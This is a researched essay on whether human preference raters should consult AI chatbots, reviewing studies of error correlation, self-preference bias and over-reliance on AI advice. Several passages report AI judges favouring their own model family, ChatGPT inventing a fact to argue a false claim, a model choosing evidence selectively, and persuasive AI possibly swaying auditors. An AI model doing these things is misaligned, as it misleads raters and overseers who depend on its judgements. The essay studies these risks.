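Raters who are paid a fixed amount per item earn less per hour when they search, so a developer who wants them to search has to pay for the extra time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair that a rater checked for errors, and the median rater earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, raters in the tone experiment had to read a prompt and two responses, check each response for seven kinds of error, and give each an overall score. It isn't surprising that they missed factual errors, even with Google available.

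Some searches also turn up bad information. If the rater in the worked example found a blog post that repeated the invented citation, they might become certain that it was real. The probability of preferring A would then be 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 without search. A rater who can't find a real but obscure paper might also decide that the model made it up, and the honest response would lose. Limiting raters to free web pages, as NVIDIA does, probably makes this mistake more common in specialist subjects.

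AI judges have the same weakness. The fact-checking system that Findeis and colleagues built relies on a language model to interpret the search results and does not separately check whether the web pages are right.

A search also returns the answer that is current on the day of labelling, but a preference label may stay in use for years. Suppose a rater correctly prefers a response that names the current head of a company. If the company replaces its head a month later, training on that label rewards an outdated answer. NVIDIA's July 2024 cut-off removes the prompts where this is most likely, but labels on the remaining prompts can still become outdated. Recording the date of each label would at least let a developer find and remove the old ones.

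Code can go out of date in a similar way. A correct program may fail because the rater's computer has a different version of some library, and a rater who doesn't read the error message closely could blame the program. Zhuo and colleagues reduce this problem with a site that installs the required packages and runs every program in a fresh, isolated environment.

### Supplied references, specialists and skipping

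If independent research is slow and unreliable, a project can supply the evidence to its raters. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, the model had to collect passages from web pages to support its answer, and raters judged the answer's claims against those passages. Raters therefore didn't have to do their own research, which OpenAI considered difficult and subjective. Giving raters the same passages also removes one source of disagreement, since raters who search separately may find different pages.

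The drawback is that the model chooses the evidence. It could quote a page that is wrong, or leave out a paragraph that contradicts its answer, and a rater who looks only at the supplied passages wouldn't find out. Lang and colleagues warn about a similar situation, in which training rewards the model for what it lets the rater see. Supplied references work best when raters can also search for themselves, even if only for claims that seem doubtful.

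Another option is to send hard items to people who already know the subject, as NVIDIA does with its science and code pairs. A chemist may spot a wrong reaction product at once and can better judge whether a web page is reliable. But specialists are expensive, and they can still miss convincing errors, as did the students who misjudged so many programs despite all being experienced in Python.

A cheaper option is to let raters skip what they can't judge. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had restricted this for contractors who rated its Gemini models' answers through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Until then, they could skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Under the new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

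Someone with no medical training can still tell whether an answer about heart disease is clear and follows the requested format. If everyone skipped medical prompts, the reward model would have to score medical answers using only what it had learned from other subjects. But a single preference label mixes clarity with correctness, and a rater who can't judge correctness will tend to favour the answer that sounds more confident. The rater's note helps only if the developer uses it, for instance by giving the label less weight or treating the label as a judgement of style alone.

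Passing skipped prompts on to specialists would avoid both problems, but it would cost more. It would also work only when raters recognise what they don't know. The rater in the worked example is 90% sure that the invented citation is real, and so has little reason to skip the pair.

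## Why language models are usually banned

The rater in the last example might learn from a chatbot that the citation is invented, so banning chatbots can cause raters to miss errors. Developers rarely explain why they accept this drawback, so anyone assessing the rule has to infer their reasons. Some of the likely reasons are more convincing than others.

### When raters share their mistakes

Projects collect several labels for each pair so that other raters can outvote one rater's mistake. If three raters each pick the better response 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84.4% of the time. All three are right 42.2% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42.2% of the time (3 × 0.75² × 0.25).

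If two of the raters copy the same assistant, which is also right 75% of the time, they always agree and form the majority, so the third rater's label never matters. The project has paid three people, but the majority label is no more accurate than one rater's, even though agreement between raters goes up.

| | Three independent raters | Two copy the same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 84.4% | 75% |
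| Two raters picked at random agree | 62.5% | 75% |
| All three agree | 43.8% | 62.5% |
| A unanimous label is right | 96.4% | 90% |

A developer who judged quality by inter-rater agreement would think the labels had improved. They would actually improve if the assistant were right more than 84.4% of the time, so this argument for a ban depends on how accurate the assistant is.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of raters:

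$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters and $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' errors, averaged over every pair, with each item scored 1 if the rater got it wrong and 0 if they got it right. The $n$ raters count as $n$ if their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), and as one if they all copy one source ($\rho = 1$). In the example, the two copiers have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0 with the third rater, so $\rho$ is 1/3 and the three count as 1.8. This figure describes how noisy the average of their votes is. A majority vote does worse because the two identical votes always win.

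The correlation has to be between errors, because two accurate raters will agree most of the time without copying. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), two models' repeated judgements seemed much more correlated than those of the other models, but the difference disappeared once the researchers analysed correct and incorrect responses separately. Honest raters also tend to make mistakes on the same hard items, so a high $\rho$ doesn't prove copying.

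The problem remains when raters use different chatbots, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the better one is known. The average error correlation was 0.44, so the nine models' votes were as informative as about two independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. On a separate task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The highest correlation on that task was between models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

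Better models may share even more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing, and more accurate models did so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

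Panels of models can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests automatic labelling of shopping data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed any one of them. People's errors also overlap. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to four to six independent people. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because the "right" answer was the one most people in a group of 100 had chosen.

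All of these experiments measured models directly, not raters who copied a chatbot's verdicts. Such raters would presumably bring the same shared errors into the labels.

NVIDIA's filtering, which keeps only the three closest scores, could then make things worse, because any filter that selects for agreement tends to favour labels with a common source. If three honest raters give a pair +3, +1 and −1, NVIDIA would drop it because the scores are too far apart. If two more raters copy a score of −2 from a chatbot, the closest three become −2, −2 and −1, so the pair enters the dataset as −2 and the other two honest scores are discarded. This is an inference from the rule, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether it happened.

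### How self-preference gets into the labels

Labels copied from an AI assistant can also favour one company's models. Suppose two responses are equally good, and one comes from the assistant's own model family. The assistant supplies 40% of the labels and picks its family's response 70% of the time, while the other raters judge for themselves and split evenly. The family's response then wins 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 58%, of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 58% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. The reward model therefore learns to score that response about 0.32 higher, even though the two are equally good, and the chatbot trained on its scores learns to write more like the assistant's family.

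Collecting more labels doesn't remove this gap. With 100 labels, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so a developer might dismiss 58% as a fluke. With 10,000 labels, chance moves the result by only half a point, and the reward model learns the wrong gap more precisely.

This calculation applies only when the assistant is related to one response and not the other. NVIDIA's 17 models came from families such as Gemma, Mistral, Phi and NVIDIA's own Nemotron, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic. A rater who asked ChatGPT would therefore not have given a related model an advantage, but one who asked Google's Gemini might have given one to Google's Gemma. If both responses come from the same model, neither has a family advantage, but the assistant may still favour the one that reads more like its own writing.

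### How much is bias and how much is quality

In an early test, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had models judge one another's answers to 50 questions and counted how often each preferred its own (*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*). They acknowledged that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer to a weak model's.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries of news articles, and GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it rose in line with their ability to recognise it. When the researchers swapped the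 labels showing who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles. This suggests that a model may favour text because it identifies the text as its own, but the study doesn't show how often the favoured summary was worse.

A later paper, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), tested models' verdicts on maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. On maths problems where only one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. A rater who copied this model's verdicts would mostly be right, but the errors would be concentrated on problems the model couldn't solve.

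A model might choose its own wrong answer because it favours its own writing, or because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their version of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning on average and other models' wrong answers about 34%. That leaves 20 points of self-preference, but from only 20 examples. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after this check. When they repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to favour their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries.

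This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated self-preference, but it only partly justifies copying the assistant's verdicts. If the assistant can't solve a maths problem, its verdict is unreliable whoever wrote the wrong answer. Errors that don't favour any model family mostly make good and bad responses harder to tell apart. Only the self-preference that remains after the check creates a gap like the one in the worked example.

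Other measurements suggest that some self-preference remains, though not in every model. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings with trained human raters' scores for more than 5,000 responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas. The bias was much worse when models compared two responses, as preference labelling usually requires, than when they scored one at a time. Combining five models' judgments reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

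*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful estimate for the worked example. Models from four families made 9,312 judgements of paired responses. Each family's responses did better with that family's judge than with the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Accounting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs barely changed the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it, since text from a judge's own family was more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

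If the assistant in the example picked the response from its own model family 57% of the time instead of 70%, that response would get 52.8% of the labels and the false gap would be about 0.11. That is about a third of the original gap, but more data still wouldn't shrink it.

Awuni and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed, which happened 55% of the time. Ties can hide favouritism, so the true effect may be larger. The models chose whichever response came first 78% of the time, and a rater who pastes a pair into a chatbot only once has no protection against this bias. The models date from 2024, and newer chatbots may be less sensitive to order.

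### Labels from an unknown source

A developer who knows about a bias can often correct it. If the copied labels in the example (40% of the total) were marked, the developer could drop them and see that the rest split evenly. If the labels were unmarked but the developer knew the share of copied labels and the assistant's bias, they could solve 0.58 = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × *p*, where *p* is the share of the other labels that favour the response. This gives *p* = 0.5. Without either kind of information, 58% could equally mean that nobody copied and people prefer the response.

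The developer also pays too much when raters copy a chatbot's verdicts. Chen and colleagues list low cost among the main attractions of model judges, and a developer who asked a model directly could also choose the model and the wording of the question. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to label data, even though they have the strongest models. This is only indirect evidence that human labels add something, but a company with a leading model has little reason to pay people to copy a chatbot.

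Unmarked AI labels can also distort tests of other models. GPT-4 decided which response was better for some RewardBench prompts, and Wang and colleagues argue that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. They could identify the problem because they knew GPT-4's role. If raters had secretly copied those judgments from GPT-4, the same flaw would have been much harder to find.

This reason for a ban depends less than any other on how good the chatbot is, because even an accurate label is less useful if the developer is wrong about where it came from.

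### Losing the rater's opinion

When a label records taste, raters who copy an assistant's choices can make a minority's taste look rarer than it is. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brisk short story and 40% prefer a slow one. The reward model should learn a gap of about 0.41 between the two stories' scores. If 40% of raters copy an assistant that always picks the brisk story, that story wins 76% of the labels and the gap grows to 1.15. People who like slow stories then seem to make up 24% of the population instead of 40%.

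Asking several chatbots doesn't restore much of this variety. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the answers of 32 models with the range of answers people gave to three sets of language questions. Together, the models reproduced that range about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The questions were about what a sentence implies, so the result may not apply exactly to stories. But Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models express a narrower range of values than people do.

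### Confidentiality and licences

A rater who pastes a pair into a chatbot sends the prompt and both responses to another company. This is a serious problem if the prompt is a private message from a user or the responses come from an unreleased model. It matters much less for NVIDIA's dataset, because the prompts came from public collections, NVIDIA filtered out personal information, and NVIDIA planned to publish the responses anyway.

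Confidentiality is mainly a reason to ban outside chatbots, since raters may paste whole prompts into them. A web search usually reveals less because the rater types only a few words, although someone could paste a whole prompt into a search box. A developer could avoid the confidentiality problem by putting a model it controls on the rating page.

Licence terms are another reason to control which model raters use. Chatbot providers commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing models, and preference data is used to train models. Before NVIDIA released responses from two of Mistral's models, it made an agreement with Mistral that allowed the responses to be used commercially.

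It isn't obvious how much these terms cover. If a rater pastes a chatbot's explanation into the justification, the dataset clearly contains the chatbot's output. If the rater reads the explanation and then enters −2, it is harder to say whether the number counts as output. The rater is usually the one who accepted the terms, and the developer may never have seen them. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so a developer needs to check the version that applies when raters do the work. Some models' licences allow this kind of use, so this reason for a ban doesn't apply to them.

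### Why not simply use AI labels?

Many developers deliberately train on AI feedback, so it seems odd to forbid raters to consult the same models. Wang and colleagues, who impose such a ban, accept that GPT-4's labels in datasets such as UltraFeedback were better than low-quality human ones. Kohli's best model chose the right response in 95.5% of RewardBench pairs. If the assistant in the first example were that accurate, two raters who copied it would raise the majority's accuracy from 84.4% to 95.5%, and the argument about shared errors would then favour letting raters copy.

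RewardBench probably overstates how well models judge. Wang and colleagues note that in its maths questions, the better response puts the final answer in a box and the worse one marks it differently. A judge can therefore learn to pick the better response without checking the maths. They also report that GPT-4 scored 86.0% on the benchmark, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, and may well match or beat an ordinary rater on many questions with a definite answer.

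A developer that collects AI labels openly knows where they came from. It can record the model and the exact instructions, show the model each pair of responses in both orders, discard verdicts that change with the order, and check a sample against human labels. It can also relabel everything when a better model comes out. The developer can do none of this when a rater submits a chatbot's verdict as their own.

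Human labels also add more to AI labels when people make them independently. Given the error correlations in Shi and colleagues' safety study, two models are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, while a model and a person are equivalent to 1.42. If the person copies the model, the two are equivalent to one judge, and the developer has paid for a label that adds no information.

These arguments support tracking where labels come from more than they support a total ban. Raters could consult a chatbot if they recorded which one they used and what it answered. They would also need to record their own verdict before asking, because afterwards even an honest rater may not know how much the chatbot influenced them.

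## What experiments show about raters deferring to AI help

Researchers measure deference by comparing people who do a task alone with people who do it with AI help, on items where the right answer is known. They look separately at the items the AI got right and those it got wrong because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, appropriate reliance means both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

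The experiment closest to raters' everyday work is the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

### Checking Gemini's facts

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Their majority verdict became the gold label, the answer the researchers treated as correct.

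Crowdworkers then judged the same sentences without the AI assistant. They could research online, so they worked under something like NVIDIA's rule, which allows search but no language model. Anyone working at home could still have opened a chatbot, though. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts with a search engine. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives an overall verdict. To check a sentence calling strawberries a source of vitamin C, it might find on one page that an adult needs 40 mg a day and on another that strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g. It would then explain that the fruit provides a large share of a day's needs and mark the sentence accurate.

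The researchers measured the assistant's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence, discarding badly formatted results, and calculating the share of the rest that gave the most common verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable results are "accurate", the assistant's verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence.

The assistant's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the raters. But on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they were right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. These are the sentences where a developer would most want human judgement and where the assistant's verdict is most likely to mislead a rater.

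### Ten versions of the rating page

Jain and colleagues next split a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no AI help. One saw only the assistant's search results, and another also saw the quotations it had selected from them. Six saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning (always with the quotations), its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a "debate", with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

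The main results for the 280 low-confidence sentences were as follows. "Clearly" means that the difference from unassisted raters was statistically significant.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
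| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Clearly higher | Lower, perhaps by chance | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Clearly higher | Lower, perhaps by chance | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Clearly higher | Clearly lower | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Clearly lower | No clear change |
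| Debate | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Jain and colleagues give the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in a figure caption but 67.3% in their statistical results. Only 67.3% fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts. The "about 45%" follows from the other two numbers in its row.

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 45%, compared with 61.5% without help. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed both.

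Quotations alone helped raters when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This fits the earlier argument for allowing search, since the assistant did the slow work of finding sources and the rater still had to decide what they meant. But Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, and an assistant can find good quotations and then draw the wrong conclusion from them, so the 64.0% doesn't measure how well raters handle misleading quotations.

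The evidence that quotations help is also weaker than the evidence that verdicts mislead. If quotations had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance 2.3% of the time. But Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and if none had any effect, the chance that at least one would produce such a result is roughly 19%. A difference as large as the harm from showing reasoning with a verdict would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so allowing for nine tests makes little difference.

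In a follow-up, the researchers offered some raters double pay for a session if they got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus made unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences the assistant got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%). But raters who saw reasoning and a verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. Quotations no longer gave a clear advantage (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

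Warnings didn't prevent over-reliance either. The instructions for assisted raters included a warning that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and the box with its output carried a note that each verdict could be wrong.

The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when one side was right. It had twice as much text as any other version, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it. Raters also took longer per sentence with every version than without help, and longest with search results alone.

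### Sending only uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues used the assistant's confidence to decide who should label each sentence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The gain over using the AI alone is the share of items that go to people, multiplied by how much more accurate people are on those items:

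$$\text{gain} = \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the raters also saw search results and quotations, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

It isn't clear how much of that last improvement came from the quotations. To collect enough votes per sentence, Jain and colleagues opened the task to everyone who had taken part before, so many of these raters had already practised. In a later round, practised raters without any AI help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so all the combined figures are probably slightly higher than they would be on new data.

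Confidence-based routing misses errors that the AI makes confidently. According to the paper's figures, the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people, so no rater would see the other 125. The method also turns 85% of the labels into AI feedback, so a developer can't use it to build a dataset of human judgements.

Routing also changes which kind of help is best. On sentences where the AI was confident, some other displays did better than quotations, presumably because the verdicts they showed were nearly always right. But a developer could use those verdicts directly, without having a rater copy them. Raters matter most on the uncertain items, and Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues that found people over-relied on the model for those items when they saw its answers.

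### What changed with practice

In the later round, unassisted raters' individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences and reached 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones. Practice probably explains most of the improvement, although less accurate raters may also have dropped out.

For these raters, quotations made no clear difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time on the uncertain sentences, significantly less often than those working alone. The AI was the same as before, but raters were now more accurate on their own, so deferring to it could lower their accuracy more.

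A project could therefore test an assistant on new recruits, find that it helps, and still be using it months later when it has become useless or harmful. Many of NVIDIA's raters gave few labels and may have had little practice. A labelling company's long-serving raters are a different case, as are specialists, and Jain and colleagues tested neither group.

Preference labelling also involves more than fact-checking, because raters must decide which mistakes matter more. If an assistant named the better response, raters might defer to it more because the question is harder, or less because they have their own opinions. The DeepMind experiment doesn't show which, so its percentages don't apply directly to projects such as *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose raters may consult language models while comparing whole responses.

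The assistant is also old by now. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes and might leave fewer sentences where crowdworkers could improve on its verdict.

### Search results or a chatbot's explanation

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a less accurate model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to fool readers. Each of the five conditions had 16 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims.

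Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages that a retrieval system had found, while others saw an explanation that ChatGPT wrote based on the same passages. ChatGPT's answers were right for 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
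| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 73% of claims correctly with passages and 74% with the chatbot's explanations. They took about two and a half minutes per claim with passages and about one minute with explanations. A rater paid a fixed amount per item therefore has a reason to prefer the chatbot, and so does a manager who checks only average accuracy and speed.

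Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People took as long as they did with the passages alone, but on the claims ChatGPT got wrong they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% without the explanation. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance in such a small experiment, but the result gives little support to the idea that raters can safely use a chatbot as long as they also have the sources.

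Showing people arguments both for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on ChatGPT, but they also lost much of the benefit of its help when it was right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim by inventing a fact. For example, it argued that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, although the source passages put him fifth.

Both experiments allow a rough estimate of how accurate an assistant must be before its conclusion helps raters more than its sources do. If ChatGPT is right with probability *a*, raters' accuracy is 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) with explanations and 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*) with passages. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.70. The same calculation with the DeepMind figures gives about 0.74.

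Many current models are more accurate than that on ordinary factual questions, but higher accuracy seems to favour showing raters the verdict only up to a point. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and raters responded to it as people did to ChatGPT, the raters would be right about 84% of the time. The developer would then get better labels by using the assistant's verdicts without the raters. Showing verdicts makes the most sense when the assistant is accurate enough to help raters but not accurate enough to replace them.

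The ways people caught errors may also have become less useful since 2023. When they correctly rejected an explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. In one case, it said that a claim about where a judge died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed the claim. If a newer model contradicts itself less often, raters would have fewer signs that it is wrong.

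### Deciding before seeing the advice

A project can also change the point at which raters see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it was wrong a quarter of the time because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

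Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. Depending on the design, they had to decide before they saw the suggestion (and could then change their answer), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

On the meals where the AI was wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately found it 8% of the time and followed the wrong suggestion 64% of the time. With the three other designs, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time and followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time.

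These designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people still did much worse than people with no AI. The designs also didn't improve overall accuracy compared with immediate suggestions, which implies that people benefited slightly less from the AI when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay.

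People found the three designs more complex than immediate suggestions, and they trusted and liked the AI more under the conditions where they did worse on its mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse. On the whole task, including the choice of replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort did significantly better on the AI's mistakes with the three designs. Raters hurrying through a long queue might benefit less from such a design than participants in a 15-minute study.

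Deciding first also gives the developer two preference labels, one from before the advice and one from after it, which is a benefit the experiment didn't measure. If a rater enters −2, sees the assistant's verdict and changes the label to +1, the developer can see the influence directly and can still use the first label. But the first label is only useful if the rater takes it seriously, and people who know they can revise an answer may put less work into it.

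### Suggestions on subjective tasks

When a task has no single right answer, researchers can measure how far AI suggestions move people's labels, but not how often the suggestions mislead people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this movement in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, using community conversations from New York and Boston. In the main part of the experiment, people read excerpts from the New York conversations, which were about vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, they chose any themes that applied from a list of 20, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

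Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the same excerpts. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, that rose to 81–87%. Full agreement among the five people on a suggested theme rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and was highest when the page highlighted the suggestions in advance. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The labels changed enough to alter what a researcher would conclude from them. By majority vote, raters without assistance found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

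The suggestions also made the models look better, though neither model had improved. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 and Llama against the human labels with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct theme and adds no wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A developer who tested an AI judge against preference labels from raters who had consulted it could likewise overestimate the judge's accuracy.

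These results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4 may have spotted themes that tired crowdworkers missed, and people said they felt more confident and understood the task better. But confidence is a poor check on label quality, because participants in Si and colleagues' experiment also felt more confident when they had evidence, including on answers they got wrong. People took longer with the suggestions, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

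Agreement between raters is also a poor check. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with the model's labels, and so agreed more with one another. Higher agreement can therefore reflect shared errors, and a subjective task has no gold labels to expose them.

An older experiment was more encouraging. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 people to sort messages from phone customers into 21 categories, such as network complaints and SIM recharges. An AI listed the five most likely categories, and people could open the full list if none fitted. People who had the AI's help were faster and 6% more accurate. They did about equally well whether the AI's first choice was right 44% or 59% of the time, which Desmond and colleagues took as a sign that people weren't simply copying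 it.

With about 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task also made deference less likely. A person can read "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" and see that it is a network complaint, so a bad suggestion is easy to reject. The AI also offered five categories instead of one, and the correct category was among them at least 86% of the time. AI suggestions are probably safer for work like this, where raters can check them at a glance, than for judging obscure facts or matters of taste.

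### Whether more persuasive models make it worse

Models have become much better at changing people's minds since most of these experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to an AI or a person who argued for it. The AI moved people's ratings by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

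The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

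Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. If raters respond the same way, a chatbot could persuade them to prefer the worse response by giving a long list of reasons, and they wouldn't notice that several were false.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention influence over people who audit AI systems as a risk but didn't test it. Their participants discussed political opinions with an AI that the researchers had told to persuade them. A rater who asks an AI which response is better usually wants a correct answer, can look up individual claims, and may spend only a few minutes on the pair. More text doesn't always persuade raters either, since those in the DeepMind debate condition seem to have ignored much of it.

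Most of the persuasive effect faded within months, but that wouldn't correct preference labels, which raters submit right after reading the chatbot's answer.

Whether a more persuasive assistant leads to worse labels also depends on how accurate it is. In the DeepMind experiment, the assistant's verdict was wrong on 39.5% of the uncertain sentences, and seeing it with the reasoning lowered raters' accuracy on those wrongly judged sentences by about 16 points. This lowered accuracy across all the uncertain sentences by about 6.5 points, before counting the gains where the verdict was right. If an assistant were wrong only 5% of the time but so persuasive that raters accepted every mistake, the loss would be only about 3 points, assuming raters working alone would have got 61.5% of those items right.

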